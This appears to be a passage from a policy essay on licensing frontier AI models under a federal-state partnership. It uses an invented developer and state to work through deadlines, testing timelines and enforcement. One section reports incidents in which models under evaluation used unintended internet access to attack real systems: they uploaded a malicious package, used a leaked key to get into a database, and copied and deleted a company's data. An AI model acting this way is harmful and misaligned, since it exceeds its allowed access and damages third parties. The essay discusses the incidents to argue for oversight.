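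Debate over preemption continued in early December without agreement. On December 1, at the Washington panel that Keith covered, Fiefia said he would reintroduce his frontier AI bill in Utah's coming session. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would block most of that bill, while Trahan's floor would let Utah keep any part stricter than federal law.

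## A worked scheme and its timetable

No pending bill sets out how a state would license a frontier model. The following scheme is an illustration that uses an invented developer, Tamarack, and an invented state, Franklin. Tamarack has its headquarters in Franklin, trains its models in a Texas data center, runs them from Virginia and Oregon, and sells access to them in every state. Before Tamarack could apply for a license, Congress would have to decide which state should issue it and whether the company needs permission only to release a model or also to test it and use it internally.

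### Which state issues the license

Licensing by place of use has the strongest democratic argument, because the people exposed to a model could vote for the officials who review it. But Tamarack would have to file 50 applications, and the strictest state could block the model nationwide.

Licensing by training site would suit a factory better than an AI developer. Inspectors in Texas could check the data center's locks and network, but the people who understand the model would be in Franklin. Developers can also rent computing from other companies and split a training run between sites, so Tamarack could choose its regulator by choosing a data center. A state that wanted the construction work and tax revenue would be tempted to regulate Tamarack leniently.

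The headquarters state has the engineers, managers and records within reach, and a company has only one headquarters. But the company can move, and most of the big developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have their headquarters in California. If six of eight developers were there and every developer needed three licenses a year, California would issue 18 of the 24, and most states would never issue one.

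Congress could spread the work by assigning each application at random to a state with an approved program, much as courts assign cases to judges. Developers then couldn't shop for a lenient state. But a state that reviewed only two or three models a year would have trouble keeping good reviewers or learning from experience.

Under the scheme, the state where a developer has its headquarters issues a single license that every other state must recognize. This home state is the one where the people who direct the developer's training runs mostly work, and a developer that moves keeps its old home state for three years. The other states receive each draft license and can file objections with the federal agency, which must answer them in writing. Texas, where the data center is located, may inspect its physical security. If the developer is foreign, or its home state has no approved program,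 the federal agency issues the license itself.

In practice the scheme would be mostly a partnership between the federal government and California. That would weaken the federal threat to take over California's program, because state officials would know that the federal agency would have to take on three quarters of the country's licensing work in one day.

### What the license has to cover

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. It reported three similar incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth.

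All four happened in hacking exercises that the company regularly runs before releasing a model. An outside partner had built the exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the models were told in their instructions that they had no access. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked a password or key that the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

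A license required only for release would have come too late to prevent any of this. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that one of the four models was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release. Such a rule would never have required a license for that model.

Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. That is a fair argument against requiring a permit for every training run, because the immediate cause was a network error that better security could have prevented. It is a less persuasive argument against regulating tests, because testers switch off a model's hacking safeguards to see what it can do, and a licensing law would require many more such tests. Government tests can also cause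 problems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where officials had deliberately given it internet access.

Internal use is harder to leave out, because if a license covers only release, a company can keep using its most capable model internally for months without one. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company, among the main obstacles to approval regulation. The problem has grown since. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recently spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for three unreleased models better than any the public has seen. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as a year ago, with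 about 80 percent of the speed-up coming from using its own AI for research.

Tamarack would therefore deal with Franklin three times over one model:

- **Before training**, it files a notice and a security plan but needs no approval. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so an approval would rest on forecasts.
- **Before internal use, or any test with safeguards off**, it needs a permit, which Franklin must grant or refuse within ten days. Someone other than the contractor who built the test must confirm that it is isolated, and the company must monitor the model live and keep full logs.
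- **Before release**, it needs the full license.

A dangerous ability might appear halfway through training, before the permit is required. Tamarack must therefore report test results at set points during the run, and Franklin can require the permit early if the results are worrying.

The company must also search its logs every month, because a rule that gives developers 72 hours to report an incident does little good if nobody has noticed it. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

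### Tamarack's license

On April 3, 2028, Tamarack files a complete application to release its new model. Franklin has 45 days to test the model and draft a decision. One of METR's standard evaluations involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day. It typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check whether the model cheated. So Franklin could fit in several rounds of tests, but nothing as thorough as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic.

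Franklin sends its draft approval to the federal agency on May 18, and the agency has 28 days to object. The agency repeats two of the tests and finds that the model breaks into more systems when it has more time. It says it will object unless Franklin adds a condition, so Franklin adds one and issues the license on June 15, 73 days after Tamarack applied.

The license lasts one year. Tamarack must keep its hacking safeguards on for every customer, report serious incidents within 72 hours and get approval for any major retraining.

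On September 5, Tamarack learns that criminals have used its model to break into a medical billing company. Tamarack had turned off a safeguard for large customers who complained that the model refused too many requests, and the criminals had opened an account posing as one of these customers. Tamarack reports the break-in on September 8. On September 12, Franklin orders Tamarack to restore the safeguard within a week.

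Tamarack restores the safeguard for new customers only. Franklin starts fining the company $1 million a day on September 20, and by September 29 it owes $10 million. If Tamarack earns $5 billion a year, or about $13.7 million a day, the fine equals about 7 percent of its revenue. Restoring the safeguard for all customers would save Tamarack money unless it drove away customers who together pay more than $1 million a day.

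On October 2, Franklin suspends part of the license. Tamarack must shut down the service that lets the model act on computers by itself, but hospitals and banks can keep using the ordinary chat service. Tamarack gets a hearing within ten days and a decision a week later. The company restores the safeguard for everyone, passes a new test, and gets its full license back on October 27.

The partial suspension came 27 days after the company discovered the break-in. That may be reasonable for a dispute over one safeguard, but it is far too slow if the criminals are still breaking into hospitals. Franklin therefore also needs the power to stop the model immediately.

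Suspension would do little if Tamarack had published the model's weights, because people could keep running their own copies. For that kind of release, nearly all the protection has to come from the review before June 15.

### Franklin's program

When Tamarack applied, Franklin had only interim approval. The federal agency had granted it on January 3, 2028, for one year without renewal, because the state had only four of the ten reviewers its plan called for and its fees were too low to pay for the rest. Until Franklin fixed both problems, the agency repeated the most important tests on every application.

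Franklin's legislature raises the fees that summer. The office has ten reviewers by December and wins full approval on January 2, 2029. Within weeks, five of the reviewers leave for AI companies. The office approves two major updates without running any tests of its own, and on March 1 the federal agency sends a deficiency notice.

If Congress had copied its deadlines from air permits, Franklin could keep its federal testing grants for 18 months after the federal government found its licensing office deficient, and its program for two years. In those two years Tamarack, at three licenses a year, could get about six more from that office.

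### What changes in two years

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model can work without help, and models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

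In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months. An 18-month deadline would allow five doublings, a 32-fold increase.

The pace has varied, and so have METR's estimates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time for models since 2023 at about 131 days (4.3 months) using its new set of tasks, and 165 days using the old set. The table applies three of these estimates to the deadlines for air permits.

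| Deadline | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days, for a federal objection | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 12 months, for a state to update its program | 10-fold | 7-fold | 3-fold |
| 18 months, for mandatory sanctions | 32-fold | 18-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 months, for a federal takeover | 100-fold | 48-fold | 11-fold |

The review of a single license holds up well under all three estimates. The deadlines for dealing with a failing state don't.

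These figures may overstate progress on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares projections based on METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, models could handle research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The projected task lengths were 33 to 41 times as long. Naam also argues that the gap is widening.

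OpenAI's own figures still show fast improvement. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate reached 35 percent in October, higher than the March rate on tasks half as long. This suggests that the length of task agents could handle at least doubled in seven months. Even if it only doubled every seven months, that length would grow about sixfold before a failing state faced a mandatory sanction.

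A longer time horizon doesn't mean a proportionally greater danger. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. The chart also leaves out biology, company safeguards and a model's willingness to do harm. When Anthropic recreated the setting of the Mythos 5 incident, it found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A licensing office would still have to decide whether 30 percent is low enough.

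The time horizon is more useful for showing how quickly a test goes out of date. METR released a larger set of tasks on January 29, 2026, and by May 8 it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable because the tasks were too easy for the best model. A federal standard that named those tasks would have needed changing after about 100 days, while state air programs normally get a year to adopt a federal change.

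### Faster rules and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to shorten the deadlines for states. The table compares the two sets of dates for Franklin.

| After the notice of March 1, 2029 | Copied from air permits | Shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin must take significant action | May 30, 2029 | March 31, 2029 |
| Mandatory sanctions begin | September 1, 2030 | May 30, 2029 |
| The federal agency takes over new licenses | March 1, 2031 | August 28, 2029 |
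| Growth in time horizons by the takeover, at METR's November pace | 100-fold | 3-fold |

Franklin could hire reviewers or contractors in 90 days, but it might not be able to pass a law that quickly, since many state legislatures meet for only part of the year. The short deadlines therefore apply to failures of staffing and testing. If the problem is a gap in Franklin's law, the state gets a full year to fix it, and the federal agency licenses the affected class of model in the meantime. Short deadlines also make it more likely that the agency will mistakenly take over from a good state office after a few bad months and then have to give the work back.

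**Standards updated by rule.** Congress could put the general duty in the statute and let the federal agency revise the list of tests every three months. Schuett and colleagues note that specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking, and that each requirement can be as specific as its subject allows. Rules about isolating a test network can be exact now, while rules about deception may have to stay general for some time. The new tests should bind developers directly under federal law, so that nobody has to wait for Franklin to amend its own rules. Developers would face uncertainty as a result. Tamarack might begin training a model in January and find in April that it has to pass a test written after it started. A three-month cycle also leaves little time for public comment, so some of the tests will be poor.

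**Short renewable licenses.** A one-year license brings a model back for review while officials still remember it. If 24 models are in service and each renewal takes four people two weeks, yearly renewals would need about four full-time reviewers. Six-month licenses would need about eight, and five-year licenses fewer than one. Yearly renewal is affordable, but it works only if a model must stop running when its license expires. In this scheme, unlike with air permits, the old license continues for at most 60 days while the state decides, so a slow review can't extend it by years.

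A licensing scheme needs a default for when the regulator misses its deadline. Under the 1938 drug law, the Food and Drug Administration had only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Approval by default, as with euro-area bank licenses, would let some models through unchecked. Refusal by default protects the public better, but it lets officials block a model by doing nothing, without giving a reason a court could examine. Under this rule, backlogs like those common in air permitting would also amount to a ban.

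The scheme treats the two governments differently when they miss a deadline. If Franklin misses its 45-day deadline, the application moves to the federal agency and Franklin loses the fee. If the federal agency misses its deadline on a minor update, the license takes effect. A much more capable model can't be licensed without a written decision, but Tamarack can ask a judge to order a decision within ten days. The remaining risk is that the agency approves the model hastily to comply with the order.

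**Emergency orders.** Either government can stop a model immediately for up to 14 days if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Tamarack can ask for a court hearing within five days, and a second order needs new evidence. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would last 45 days. A two-week order stopping all of Tamarack's services would cost it about $190 million in revenue and harm customers who depend on them. An administration could also use this power against a company it disliked. For both reasons, the government issuing the order has to state its evidence, if necessary to a judge in private.

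**Sunset clauses.** It is safer to let individual tests expire after a year, unless the agency renews them, than to set an expiry date for the whole law. An expiry date for the law would force Congress to reconsider it, but if Congress failed to act, nobody would need a license. With expiring tests, outdated ones would lapse without anyone having to campaign against them. If the agency did not renew the tests, the general duty in the statute would remain, though it would be harder to enforce.

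A single federal team could run the main tests once and send the results to whichever state was deciding. Franklin would still need staff to set conditions, inspect the company and investigate incidents, but perhaps four people instead of ten. Because the federal team would already know the models, it could also take over a state's program in days. However, Franklin would probably miss anything the federal team missed, so the states would lose much of their value as a second opinion unless they could still order their own tests.

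### Who would run the tests

Suppose the shared team reviews 24 new models a year, with five people spending 45 days on each. That takes about 17 full-time staff. Yearly renewals add four, and incidents and inspections might need ten more, for a total of about 30. At $500,000 each for pay and overhead, they would cost $15 million a year.

The federal reviewers would also need to use AI heavily. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. If 30 reviewers used as much on 250 working days a year, their usage would add $18 million to the annual cost. That would bring the total to $33 million, or about $4 million for each of eight developers, which is trivial for companies of this size.

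The federal government spends much less than that now. The Commerce Department's testing center, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Other accounts put CAISSI's appropriation at $15 million. In October, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI agent use each used at least $23,000 worth a day. At that rate, two researchers would use more than CAISSI's entire budget in a year.

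AI can't yet replace most of these reviewers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR rates the latest models as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year ago. A licensing office might therefore need fewer people to write its tests by 2028, though it would be unwise to let a developer's model write the tests for its successor.

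Money would not solve CAISSI's other problems. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some people think the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics worry that politics will influence its findings. A Democratic governor who received a deficiency notice from such an office would probably suspect a political motive, even if all her state's reviewers had in fact quit.

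In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A licensing statute would also need to give the center a director who serves a fixed term, fees it can spend without waiting for an appropriation, and a duty to publish its reasons for finding a state deficient. Without these, after the August 2029 takeover of Franklin's program, Tamarack's next application would go to an office that may have neither a permanent director nor enough reviewers to read it.
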